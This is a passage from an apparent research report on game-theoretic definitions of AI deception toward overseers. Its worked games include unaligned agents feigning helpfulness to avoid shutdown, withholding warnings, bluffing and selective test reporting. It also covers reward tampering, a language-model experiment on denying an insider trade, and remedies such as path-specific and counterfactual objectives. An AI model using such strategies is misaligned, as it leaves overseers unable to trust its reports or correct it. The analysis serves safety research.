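Suppose the overseer lets a helpful agent continue with probability $c$ and always shuts down an unhelpful one. An unaligned agent then earns $20c - 11$ by helping and −9 by not helping, so it helps if $c$ is at least 0.1. Every value of $c$ from 0.1 to 1 therefore gives an equilibrium in which all agents help. The agent's average payoff is $20c - 10$, which ranges from −8 to 10. Ward and colleagues study the case $c = 1$, which gives the agent the highest average payoff of these equilibria.

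If aligned agents are even slightly rarer than unaligned ones, these equilibria all vanish. Let the probability that an agent is aligned be 1/3. Unaligned agents cannot always help at an equilibrium, because the overseer would then shut down helpful agents and helping would be a wasted effort. Nor can they never help, because the overseer would then trust any agent that did. They must help with some probability $r$ that leaves the overseer indifferent:

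$$\Pr(\text{aligned} \mid \text{help}) = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + 2r/3} = \frac{1}{1+2r} = \frac12, \qquad \text{so } r = \frac12.$$

Unaligned agents will mix in this way only if helping and not helping pay the same, which requires $20c - 11 = -9$, or $c = 1/10$. The overseer thus lets a helpful agent continue one time in ten. An aligned agent earns −7 by helping and −11 by not helping, so it always helps. The game has no other equilibrium at this prior. Among thirty agents, the average outcome is:

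| | Number | Left running | Shut down |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aligned, helps | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Unaligned, helps | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Unaligned, does not help | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Nine of the overseer's ten mistakes are shutdowns of aligned agents. The overseer's average payoff is 1/3, which it could also get by shutting down every agent regardless of behaviour.

The definitions still apply, but the naive policy no longer serves as the alternative. Unaligned agents now earn −9 whether they help or not, so helping only when aligned is a best response. An agent that helps only when *unaligned* does worse, because it earns −11 instead of −7 when aligned. The overseer's best response to that policy is to shut down the helpful agents and leave the others running. That would leave ten of the thirty agents running instead of two, so there is an influence incentive. An overseer that saw the agent's type would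 again choose $H = T$ whatever the agent did, so there is a signalling incentive. It would also leave ten agents running instead of two, so there is a deception incentive.

However, neither type of agent gains from the overseer's ignorance. If the overseer could see the agent's type, an unaligned agent would still earn −9, and an aligned agent would earn 11 instead of −7. An agent can therefore have a deception incentive without being better off than it would be under full transparency. The incentive implies that the agent's equilibrium policy leaves the overseer acting differently from how it would if it knew the truth.

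In this equilibrium, the overseer correctly believes that a helpful agent is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned. The economist Joel Sobel argues in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019) that a rational receiver with correct probabilities can still be deceived. He defines a message as deceptive if the sender could have sent another that left the receiver's belief closer to the truth. One of his examples has the same structure as the game with a prior of 1/3. Under his definition, an unaligned agent deceives when it helps, because not helping would have made the overseer certain that it was unaligned. An aligned agent's help is not deceptive, because nothing else it could do would make it look more aligned. Sobel's definition can therefore identify which acts mislead, whereas a deception incentive is a property of the whole equilibrium.

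### What counts as a truthful policy

Ward and colleagues call an agent's policy *truthful* about a variable if every best response to it has the overseer act as though it had observed that variable. Such a policy need not be literally honest. For example, an agent that helped only when unaligned would be truthful about its type, because an overseer that knew this policy could reverse its own rule. Sobel similarly observes that sellers who exaggerate the quality of their goods do not deceive buyers who fully discount the exaggeration.

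If the agent's equilibrium policy is truthful about a variable, the agent has no incentive to deceive the overseer about that variable. This follows almost directly from the definitions. A converse also holds with two players. If the agent has a signalling incentive and its policy is not truthful, it has a deception incentive.

To prove the converse, Ward and colleagues suppose that the agent has a signalling incentive but no deception incentive. The overseer's equilibrium decision then matches a best response it could make if it saw the variable, so seeing the variable would not raise its payoff. Every best response without the observation is therefore still a best response with it, which makes the agent's policy truthful. The argument fails with three or more players, because a policy might inform the overseer at the equilibrium in question but not if a third player responded differently.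 Such a policy would be neither truthful nor, at that equilibrium, deceptive.

Requiring a signalling incentive leaves a gap in the definition of a deception incentive. In a variant constructed for this report, the overseer also has no use for an aligned agent that does not help. It gains 1 for leaving a helpful aligned agent running or for shutting down any other agent, and loses 1 otherwise. With equal numbers of each type, the earlier equilibrium still holds, so every agent helps and the overseer leaves them all running, including the unaligned half. But in the comparison game, where the overseer sees the agent's type, it would still shut down an aligned agent for not helping, so the agent can still influence it. The agent therefore has no signalling incentive about its type and no deception incentive, although the overseer makes the same mistakes as before.

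Ward and colleagues acknowledge that influence may work partly by signalling and partly in some other way, and they see no clear way to separate the two without modelling beliefs explicitly. An analyst who finds no deception incentive should therefore check whether the signalling condition failed because the overseer is well informed or because the agent has a second way to influence the overseer.

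### When truth is best for the overseer

An overseer that sees an extra variable can always ignore it, so its best payoff cannot fall if the other players' policies stay fixed and observing the variable does not itself reduce the payoff. Ward and colleagues use this to prove that truthful policies give the overseer its highest payoff, provided that the agent affects that payoff only through the overseer's decision. In the shutdown game, a truthful agent would let the overseer earn 1 every time. At the equilibria above, the overseer averages 0 when half of agents are aligned and 1/3 when a third are.

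The proviso matters because informing someone can itself do harm. If an agent could prove its type only by destroying something the overseer values, the overseer might be better off if the agent stayed silent.

Ward and colleagues write the proviso as a statistical independence condition, which says that once the overseer's decision is known, the agent's action gives no further information about the overseer's payoff. Taken literally, this would exclude the shutdown game, because the action can be evidence about the type, which affects the payoff. In the diagram, they check a causal condition instead, that the agent's action can affect the overseer's payoff only through the overseer's decision.

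Under the causal condition, the theorem needs a further restriction. Let $X$ and $Y$ be independent variables, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let the overseer's payoff be $H(X + 10Y)$. The agent sees both variables but can send only one of two messages. If it truthfully reports $X$, the overseer's average payoff is 1, compared with 10 if it reports $Y$. Reporting one variable truthfully is therefore best for the overseer only if it does not displace more useful information about another. This counterexample is also original to this report.

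### What direct observation achieves

If the overseer observes a variable at every decision it makes, no agent can have a signalling incentive about that variable, and so none can have an incentive to deceive the overseer about it. This is because the comparison game only adds a link that already exists, which makes it identical to the original game. An agent cannot both have and lack an influence incentive at the same equilibrium.

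Direct observation is therefore the most obvious remedy for deception. It is a complete remedy in the shutdown game, because the type is the only hidden variable that matters to the overseer. But the result covers only the observed variable, and an overseer of a real system will usually see some relevant facts and miss others.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study a game in which a human and an AI assistant share the same payoff but see different things. The assistant can act immediately, shut itself down, or wait for the human to approve or stop the action. If the human's observations already contain everything useful in the assistant's, the assistant can always wait without loss. When the human would still lack some of that information, giving them more can make the assistant wait less.

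In one of their examples, the assistant has code that would delete some files, and the human has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of an operating system, each equally likely. The code is equally likely to be type A or type B. Only the assistant sees the code type. Running the code pays as follows, and not running it pays 0:

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

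If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the best joint plan is for the assistant always to wait. The human then approves version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If the human sees the full version number, the assistant does best to run type A code without asking and wait only with type B. When asked, the human then knows that the code is type B and can refuse only version 1.0. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant bypasses the human half the time.

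The two players in this example want the same outcome, so nothing in it resembles deception. The example shows that an overseer can become better informed and better off while losing some of its opportunities to intervene. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who infers nothing from the assistant's waiting, in which case more information can lower the shared payoff. The guarantee that an extra observation never hurts therefore depends on the overseer making full use of everything it sees.

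The human can also have private information. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reverse the roles, so that the human sends messages about their preferences to a robot that wants to satisfy them. The human has no incentive to lie in this game. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), only the human knows what they want, and only the AI knows how good its proposal is likely to be.

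### An overseer misled as a side effect

The agent in the shutdown game wants the overseer to leave it running. In SmartVault, which Ward and colleagues adapt from a thought experiment by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the overseer's decision does not affect the agent's payoff.

A diamond is equally likely to be in a vault or missing. The agent knows which and can either state the answer plainly or give a precise prediction in coordinates that no human can understand. It earns 1 for a precise prediction and 0 for a plain statement. The human overseer sees the agent's output, guesses whether the diamond is there, and earns 1 for a correct guess.

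At every equilibrium the agent gives the coordinates. The overseer learns nothing from them, so whatever it guesses, it is right half the time. If the agent stated the answer plainly, it would earn less and the overseer would always guess correctly, so the agent has an influence incentive on the guess. If the overseer could look in the vault, this influence would disappear and the overseer's guesses would be different. By the 2022 definition, the agent therefore has an incentive to deceive.

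The definition has to compare the guesses case by case here. An overseer that tossed a coin would guess "diamond" half the time, just as often as one that looked in the vault, but only the guesses of the one that looked would depend on whether the diamond was there.

No path leads from the overseer's guess to the agent's payoff, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the guess. Someone who looked only at control incentives would therefore miss that the overseer is misled. But the agent would behave the same way if the overseer did not exist, so "incentive to deceive" is a strange description of its situation.

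### Withholding what the agent does not know

In the reveal-or-deny game, the agent decides whether a human overseer receives an intelligence report that the agent cannot read. The report predicts an incoming nuclear attack with probability $p$, and otherwise predicts none. The overseer then decides whether to launch a strike. The overseer earns 1 for launching when the report predicts an attack or for holding back when it predicts none, and −1 otherwise. The agent earns 1 if the overseer holds back and −1 if the overseer launches.

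Without the report, the overseer acts on whichever prediction is more likely. If $p = 0.8$, it would launch every time, so the agent reveals the report to prevent the one launch in five that the report would not support. The agent has a signalling incentive but no deception incentive, because the overseer acts on the truth. If $p = 0.2$, the overseer would never launch without the report, so the agent withholds it. The overseer then responds to none of the predicted attacks, and its average payoff is 0.6 instead of 1. Ward and colleagues classify this as an incentive to deceive.

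The agent has the same preferences and abilities in both cases. It reveals or withholds the report depending on what the overseer would do without the report, so sharing information once is weak evidence that an agent will do so again when the odds change.

### Whether these cases are deception

*Alignment of Language Agents* gives a definition of deception that treats the two games differently. Under this definition, adapted from work on animal signals, an agent is deceptive when a person responds to its signal, or to its withholding of one, in a way that benefits the agent and would be appropriate if some false claim were true. The benefit requirement is meant to distinguish deception from error.

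SmartVault fails this test because the agent doesn't benefit from the overseer's guess. The reveal-or-deny game plausibly passes it when the report predicts an attack. In that case the overseer holds back, which benefits the agent and would be appropriate if no attack were coming.

Philosophers disagree about both features. James Mahon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, reports that many think deception must be intentional and use "mislead" for the wider category. Philosophers also disagree about whether someone who lacks a true belief, but doesn't hold a false one, has been deceived. If someone hides part of a newspaper and so keeps a reader from learning about an earthquake, Mahon suggests that the reader is "in the dark" rather than deceived. The overseer in SmartVault is in the dark in this sense, since it correctly regards both answers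 as equally likely. The agent's ignorance in the reveal-or-deny game is less of an obstacle to calling its behavior deception. Some philosophers hold that a man who persuades someone that a dangerous bridge is safe deceives her even if he has no opinion about the bridge.

Ward and colleagues describe the breadth of their definition as both a strength and a weakness. They argue that a guarantee against deception in the broad sense gives stronger assurance because it covers falsehoods, omissions and side effects. They suggest that a later definition could use control incentives to separate intentional from unintentional deception. They also consider basing the definition on honesty, meaning that an agent accurately signals what it has observed. This would exclude the reveal-or-deny game, but they warn that an agent could then satisfy the definition by manipulating its own beliefs.

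The defence is persuasive about the overseer's losses. A person guarding a vault needs to know whether the diamond is there, and is no better off because the agent meant no harm. But a broad definition can reassure the overseer only if it covers every case in which the agent's policy keeps the overseer from acting on the truth, and the variant with a second route of influence shows that this definition does not. The two games also need different fixes. A designer could fix SmartVault by rewarding the agent for plain statements, while the agent in the reveal-or-deny game has a reason to resist giving up the report. Calling SmartVault "misleading as a side effect" would keep it within the analysis without suggesting that the agent wants the overseer to be wrong.

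### Which equilibrium the players reach

Each of these incentives holds at a particular equilibrium. With equal numbers of each type, the agent also has a deception incentive at the shutdown game's strange equilibrium, in which no agent helps and the overseer would shut down any that did. Helping only when aligned would lower the agent's average payoff from 10 to 1 and lead the overseer to shut down half of all agents. Agents therefore do useful work only in the equilibrium where every agent helps, but they have an incentive to deceive in both.

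Game theorists use *refinements* to exclude equilibria that depend on implausible behaviour. Ward and colleagues name two as future work. The first, *subgame perfect* equilibrium, excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) had already adapted it to games drawn as diagrams. The second, *perfect Bayesian* equilibrium, requires each player to act sensibly on its beliefs and to update them correctly whenever the other players' policies allow it.

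Neither refinement removes the strange equilibrium. The overseer never learns the agent's type, so its choice after seeing help does not start a separate game to which subgame perfection could apply. Because no agent helps in this equilibrium, there is also no correct way to update after seeing help, so the overseer can believe that a helpful agent must be unaligned.

A refinement by the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps, whose "Wimp-Surly" game Ward and colleagues adapted, does remove the strange equilibrium. In that equilibrium, an unaligned agent already earns 11, the most it can get, so it could not gain by helping. An aligned agent earns 9 but would earn 11 if it helped and the overseer left it running. The overseer should therefore conclude that a helpful agent is aligned, and once it does, aligned agents start to help.

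In the reveal-or-deny game, whether the agent has a deception incentive depends on the equilibrium. Ward and colleagues state that it has one at every Nash equilibrium when $p$ is below 0.5, but their definitions do not support this. Suppose the agent always withholds the report and the overseer never launches, even after receiving a report of an attack. Since no report ever arrives, never launching does not lower the overseer's payoff, and it is a best response. The agent now gets a payoff of 1 whether it withholds or reveals the report. No policy gives it less, so it has no influence incentive and no deception incentive, although the overseer is just as uninformed.

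Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium, because an overseer that did receive a warning would do better to launch. Under this requirement, the agent strictly prefers to withhold the report, and the deception incentive returns. To certify that an agent has no incentive to deceive, an analyst must therefore justify the overseer's responses to messages it never receives as well as to those it does.

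## Defining deception by belief and intention

A deception incentive can exist when the overseer's mistake is only a side effect, as in SmartVault, where the agent earns more by answering in unreadable coordinates. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, proposed a narrower definition that requires intention. They follow the philosopher Thomas Carson, for whom deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. An agent deceives a target about a proposition, such as "the agent is aligned", when:

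1. the agent intends to bring about the target's decision;
2. the target believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. the agent does not believe the proposition.

Ward and colleagues define belief and intention by how the players behave, so an analyst can check all three conditions in a causal game without deciding whether an AI system has a mind. Unlike a deception incentive, this definition applies case by case, so an agent following a single policy can deceive the overseer when it is unaligned but not when it is aligned.

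### The war game

The main example is a game between a signaller, in the role of the agent, and a target, in the role of the overseer. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and chooses whether to defend or retreat. The target sees this action but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller earns 2 if the target does not attack, and another 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

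| Signaller's action | Target's decision | Strong signaller earns | Weak signaller earns |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Defend | Hold back | 3 | 2 |
| Defend | Attack | 1 | 0 |
| Retreat | Hold back | 2 | 3 |
| Retreat | Attack | 0 | 1 |

In the equilibrium that Ward and colleagues study, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it bluffs. The target therefore learns nothing from a defence. Nine signallers in ten are strong, so the target averages 0.9 by not attacking and 0.1 by attacking. Compared with honestly retreating when weak, bluffing raises the signaller's average from 2.8 to 2.9 and lowers the target's from 1 to 0.9.

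A player believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. Philosophers call this *acceptance* and distinguish it from belief, but Ward and colleagues argue that acceptance is what matters between players who have reasons to influence each other's behaviour. To test for it, the analyst adds an information link that lets the target observe whether the signaller is strong. The target would then attack weak signallers and spare strong ones. Without the link, it spares them all, as though it knew each was strong. It therefore believes that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false one time in ten.

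*Intention.* A player intends to influence a variable if that influence was its reason for choosing its policy over some alternative. The test is to suppose that the effect would happen anyway and ask whether the alternative would then be just as good. Let $\pi$ be the policy of always defending, $\hat\pi$ the honest policy, and $H_\pi$ the decision the target makes when the signaller follows $\pi$. The signaller intends to influence the target's decision if

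$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[\,\mathcal U\,] \le \mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\,\mathcal U_{H_\pi}],$$

provided that the honest policy is worse without this guarantee. Always defending earns 2.9. Honesty earns 2.8 as things stand, but would earn 3 if the target were certain to hold back. The signaller bluffs, then, to stop the target from attacking. Under the 2023 definition, a player that intends to influence a variable intends to bring about the best possible outcome of that variable, which here is that the target holds back.

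The result depends on which alternative policy is used for comparison. Always retreating would earn only 2.1 even if the target were certain to hold back, so comparing with that policy alone would show no intention.

The signaller defends both when it is strong and when it is weak, so its behaviour does not respond to its strength. By the definition, it therefore does not believe that it is strong, and all three conditions for deception hold whenever it is weak. Oddly, it does not count as believing that it is weak either, although it can see that it is. The definition requires that the deceiver not believe the falsehood, but does not require it to know the truth.

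### Accidents and honest mistakes

Suppose one submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield to another, but noise garbles the message and the second submarine acts on a false belief. The sender intended to influence the receiver to take the safe course. It did not intend the wrong decision, so it did not deceive the receiver.

The definition also excludes false statements that the speaker believes. For example, a tennis umpire who sees correctly 99% of the time might mistakenly believe a ball is in and call it in. The player now has a false belief, and the umpire meant the player to accept the call. But the umpire believed it too, so this is an error, not deception. For an overseer, the two exclusions cover a report corrupted by a faulty connection and a report from an agent with a faulty sensor.

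Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a version of the submarine story in which a spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into the mines. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine picks the mined route at random, the spy gets the result they wanted but did not intentionally cause it, because the submarine would have taken that route whatever the spy had signalled.

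### Intention and control incentives

Ward and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that intention has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, a directed path from the agent's decision to the agent's utility that passes through the variable. Without such a path, the agent cannot intentionally cause any outcome of the variable. Every graph with such a path is compatible with at least one model in which the agent intentionally causes an outcome of the variable.

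A control incentive concerns what optimal policies gain or lose through a variable, while intention concerns the agent's reasons for its actual policy, which are particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to burn anyway. So he intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knows the fire will destroy it.

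The reporting example shows the difference for an overseer. When the check finds one fault in ten, the agent always reports "fine" and averages 9.1, while honest reporting would average 7. If the overseer were certain to leave the agent running when the check misses a fault, honest reporting would average 9.7. The agent therefore intends the overseer to leave a faulty machine running. When the check finds half the faults, the agent reports every fault and the overseer stops it. The agent has a control incentive on the overseer's decision here too, but it does not intend the overseer to stop it, because a guaranteed stop would only make lying worse. It does intend the overseer to leave it running when the machine works.

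The 2024 paper also corrects a flaw in the 2023 definition, which took the idea of a "best possible outcome" from earlier work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Suppose a recommender profits when a user keeps watching. The user sometimes falls asleep with the app on, which is the best outcome for the recommender, though the recommender cannot influence it. Under the 2023 definition, the recommender intends this outcome but does not intend the viewing that its addictive content causes. The definition could miss an agent's lie in the same way. Suppose the agent lies so that the overseer will leave it running, but the overseer occasionally promotes agents for unrelated reasons. Promotion is the better outcome, so the agent would not count as intending to be left running, even though its lie led to that decision. The 2024 definition avoids this by considering only outcomes that the agent's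 policy affected.

### SmartVault and the dispute over intention

The table below shows the results of applying the 2023 conditions to the games that illustrated deception incentives. In every row, the agent does not believe the proposition, so the results depend on the other two conditions.

| Case | Agent intends the overseer's decision | Overseer has a false belief | Deception (2023) | Deception incentive (2022) |
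|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown game: an unaligned agent helps and stays on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown variant in which the agent has a second route of influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reveal-or-deny: the agent withholds a warning that the overseer would have acted on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SmartVault: the diamond is missing and the overseer guesses that it is there | No | Yes | No | Yes |

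The newer definition closes the gap left by the older one's signalling condition. The agent in the shutdown variant now counts as deceiving the overseer. In the reveal-or-deny game, the agent counts as deceiving the overseer about a warning it never read, because the definition requires only that it lack the belief that there was no warning.

In SmartVault, the graph alone rules out intention, because the overseer's guess does not affect the agent's utility. The dispute is over whether an agent's reason for its behaviour should affect whether that behaviour is called deceptive.

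In *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) define deception without requiring intention. They call a signal deceptive if the receiver's response benefits or could benefit the sender, the response is rational given what the receiver believes, and this belief differs from the sender's own. They point out that researchers can measure the effects of a model's signals but cannot be sure whether its written reasoning reveals a genuine intention. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a study of lying by language models, also relies on observable behaviour, partly because definitions that assume models have beliefs may anthropomorphise them.

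A definition based on effects must still specify which effects count. The 2022 definition depends on whether the overseer would act differently if it knew the truth, so it includes SmartVault. Chen and colleagues, like *Alignment of Language Agents*, require the sender to gain. Their definition excludes the game because the sender doesn't benefit, not because the sender lacks intention.

A small change to the game separates the two reasons. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 0.1 whenever the overseer guesses "diamond", perhaps through a satisfaction score. The overseer still learns nothing from the coordinates, so it may as well guess "diamond" every time, and the agent now benefits from the overseer's wrong guesses. On a natural reading, this meets the survey's three conditions. But the agent would give the coordinates for the payment of 1 even if the guess were fixed, so it still doesn't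 meet the 2023 test for intention.

The survey, however, uses further tests to separate deception from hallucination, in which a model produces false content through error. A false signal counts as strategic if the sender is more likely to use it when it pays more, if it recurs in similar situations, and if it changes what the receiver does. The bonus example fails the first test, because the agent gives the coordinates with or without the bonus. That test is also close to the test for intention, since both depend on whether the agent would behave differently if misleading the receiver made no difference to it. To exclude accidents, Chen and colleagues therefore bring back much of what they had set aside.

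Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues for keeping intention in the definition of deception, using the example of a machine that tosses two coins. One coin determines whether the machine says it will trade on inside information, and the other determines whether it says it will admit the trade or cover it up. A quarter of the time, the machine announces a trade and a cover-up, but nothing in it chose the cover-up for its effect on anyone. Biasing the coins toward this output would make it more common without making the machine more deceitful.

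In an experiment by Shkolnikov, two language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, each played a trading system that had acted on a secret tip and had to report to a manager. In some versions the manager already knew about the tip, so denying it could not mislead them. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured denial before any random sampling of its answer. Both models favoured it more when the manager did not already know, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. The effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov worded the question. With positive framing it was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen, but with negative framing it was 8 points and 1 point.

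The experiments could not establish where any deceptive goal came from, since the prompt or the training data might have supplied it. Shkolnikov sees this as a reason not to attribute goals of their own to the models. It does not affect the 2023 definition, which depends on the purpose of an agent's policy, not on how the agent acquired it.

A definition of deception that requires intention could still cover SmartVault. The 2024 paper notes that lawyers also recognise *indirect* intent, which covers the near-certain side effects of what someone directly intends. For example, a person who blows up a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. By that standard, a SmartVault agent that could foresee the overseer's confusion would intend it, although the formal definitions capture only direct intent.

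The narrower concept still helps predict what an agent will do when the overseer's situation changes. If someone installs a camera in the vault, the SmartVault agent has no reason to interfere with it, but an unaligned agent in the shutdown game would have a strong reason to interfere with a device that revealed its type. An overseer should use the broad definition to determine whether it is being misled, but it needs the narrow one to determine whether the agent will resist a remedy.

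### Reading beliefs and intentions from behaviour

Ward and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends. Belief is harder to identify than intention when nothing the agent does depends on the proposition. In the reporting example, no decision depends on the overseer's fault log, so the overseer has no belief about its contents under the paper's definition. An agent that leaves the log falsely empty therefore deceives nobody. If an auditor relies on the log a year later, only a diagram that includes the auditor can show the deception.

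The 2024 paper offers a test for intention that requires no knowledge of the agent's goals. The analyst guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with the definition based on the agent's own beliefs and utility if the agent does as well as possible after every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain.

Researchers have applied the test of intention to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the end of a level. One agent still ran to the end of the level when the coin was put directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course when the coin moved, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

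The test gave a misleading result on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. A user asked it to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user had that knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence, which was meant to change only what the user knew, may instead have made the model recognise what the text was or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm.

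This problem is likely to be common with language models, because an experimenter usually intervenes by editing the prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that changing the context easily alters what a model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

Another approach is to ask the model what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, takes a model's belief to be the answer it gives when it is under no pressure to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. It then compares this belief with what the model states under pressure. This method could identify a belief for a player like the weak signaller, whose actions don't reveal one.

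Asking a model later what it believed can also prompt it to make up an answer it did not have before. Shkolnikov told the same two models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only that they had done so. When asked later, they gave answers spread across all ten options. They could not have settled on a particular option earlier, because the text before the question was identical in every run, and so was the model's state. When the prompt instead specified the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of their answer probability. The risk is smaller for settled facts than for arbitrary choices, but an answer in a new conversation is still only indirect evidence of what a model took to be true in an old one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that honesty has no operational definition when researchers cannot tell what, if anything,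 a model takes to be true.

### Degrees of belief

The other main limitation that Ward and colleagues name is that belief as acceptance is all or nothing. In the war game, the target is 90% sure that the signaller is strong. In the shutdown game, the overseer thinks a helpful agent is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned, yet it leaves every agent running. Under the definition, the overseer believes that each agent is aligned, just as the target believes that each signaller is strong.

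Acceptance also depends on the stakes. Suppose the signaller always defends, but the target would earn 10 for attacking a weak one. Attacking every time would earn 1 on average, compared with 0.9 for holding back. The target would therefore attack everyone and count as believing that every signaller is weak, even though it thinks each one has only a one in ten chance of being weak. Similarly, an overseer that stops every agent counts as believing that every agent is dangerous, even if it is only taking precautions.

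Graded measures of deception can distinguish an overseer with a slight doubt from one that is confidently wrong. In *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024) propose a theory based on regret, in which the degree of deception depends on a person's beliefs, actions and utility. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) introduces a measure called belief misalignment, which matches human judgements of deception more closely than four earlier metrics. But someone must decide how much deception is too much, and estimating an overseer's degree of confidence requires more evidence than which button it presses.

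### True but selective statements

An agent can mislead an overseer without stating anything false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites research in which language models used careful phrasing to shift the interpretation of legislation while remaining literally accurate. The 2023 definition can cover such cases because it refers to what the target believes, not to whether the agent's words are true.

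Suppose a system must pass two independent tests and has a 0.8 probability of passing each. The agent sees both results and shows the overseer one of them, without indicating which test it came from. The agent wants the overseer to approve the system. The overseer gains 1 for approving a system that passed both tests or rejecting one that did not, and loses 1 otherwise. If the agent shows a pass whenever it has one, two thirds of the systems shown with a pass have passed both tests, so the overseer does best to approve them all. The other third failed one test.

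In those cases the agent deceives the overseer about whether the system passed both tests. The overseer acts as though the system passed both, and would reject the system if it knew about the failure. The agent shows a passing result to win approval, and would do so whether or not the system had failed the other test. But if the analyst checks the proposition "the system passed the test whose result the agent showed", the overseer's belief is true and the same behaviour does not count as deception. The classification therefore depends on whether the analyst chooses the proposition that matters to the overseer's decision.

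Whether an agent is deceiving the overseer also depends on why it selects the result it shows. Suppose an agent always shows the result of the same test, perhaps because it has room for only one. The overseer will still approve some systems that failed the other test. If the agent would follow that rule even when approval was certain, it is summarising, not deceiving, although the overseer still lacks a result it needs.

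## Changes to the graph that remove the incentive

A control incentive on the overseer's decision requires a directed path from the agent's decision, through the overseer's, to the agent's utility. A designer can remove the incentive by cutting that path either before the overseer's decision, so that the agent's choices no longer affect it, or after, so that the overseer's decision no longer affects the agent's utility.

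A designer can rarely make either cut in the world, because an overseer who reads an agent's reports will react to them. But the designer can train the agent on an objective that leaves the path out. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) point out in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that the agent's incentives then follow from the altered graph, although the agent still acts in the original world, where the overseer reacts to it but the agent gains nothing from the reaction.

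### Frozen models and frozen goals

Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, so it can increase its reward by shaping the user's opinions. One remedy is to learn a model of the user's preferences in advance, freeze it, and reward the system for the clicks that the model predicts. This removes the edge from the user's opinions to the reward. A designer could likewise score an agent's reports with a frozen model of the overseer's past judgements, so that the agent could not raise its score by flattering the overseer or wearing them down. The drawback is that a frozen model does not reflect any later change in the person's views, even one the agent did not cause.

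Some overseers correct the agent's goal while it works. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020) notes that if an agent learns its reward function from a person while also maximising it, the person's feedback becomes a target for optimisation. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The agent's designers want diamonds in the goal area, but its reward function initially rewards rocks instead. The user corrects the reward function if the agent walks past them. The agent can also change the reward function by standing on certain squares. An agent that maximises the reward it observes changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

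A possible fix is to have the agent judge all future outcomes by its current reward function. Later changes to the reward function then bring it no direct benefit, but they would still change its later actions, which affect outcomes it cares about now. An agent that takes this into account avoids the user and gathers rocks. The designer can remove this indirect incentive by having the agent plan as if its current reward function will govern all its future actions. That agent neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and it gathers diamonds after the user corrects it. The guarantee requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the reward function, for example, the agent might gain by changing it to win their cooperation.

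### Counterfactual rewards

A *counterfactual reward* lets an agent plan for future corrections, which an agent that ignores them can't do. The designer chooses a fixed, safe policy, and the agent predicts what reward function the user would have given it had it followed that policy. It then acts to maximise that reward. In the grid example, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The user would then have set the reward for diamonds, so the agent collects diamonds whatever happens to the actual settings. This cuts the edge from the actual reward function to the reward. The reward instead depends on a copy of the user in an imagined world that the agent's actual decisions cannot affect.

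The agent still has a reason to find out what the user would have said, and it might do so by forceful interrogation. It may also ignore a real correction. Suppose the user sees the agent's work, notices an unexpected danger and changes the goal. If the safe policy would never have revealed the danger, the user would not have made that correction in the imagined world, so the agent does not count it. The agent also needs an accurate causal model of how the user decides.

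### Decoupled approval

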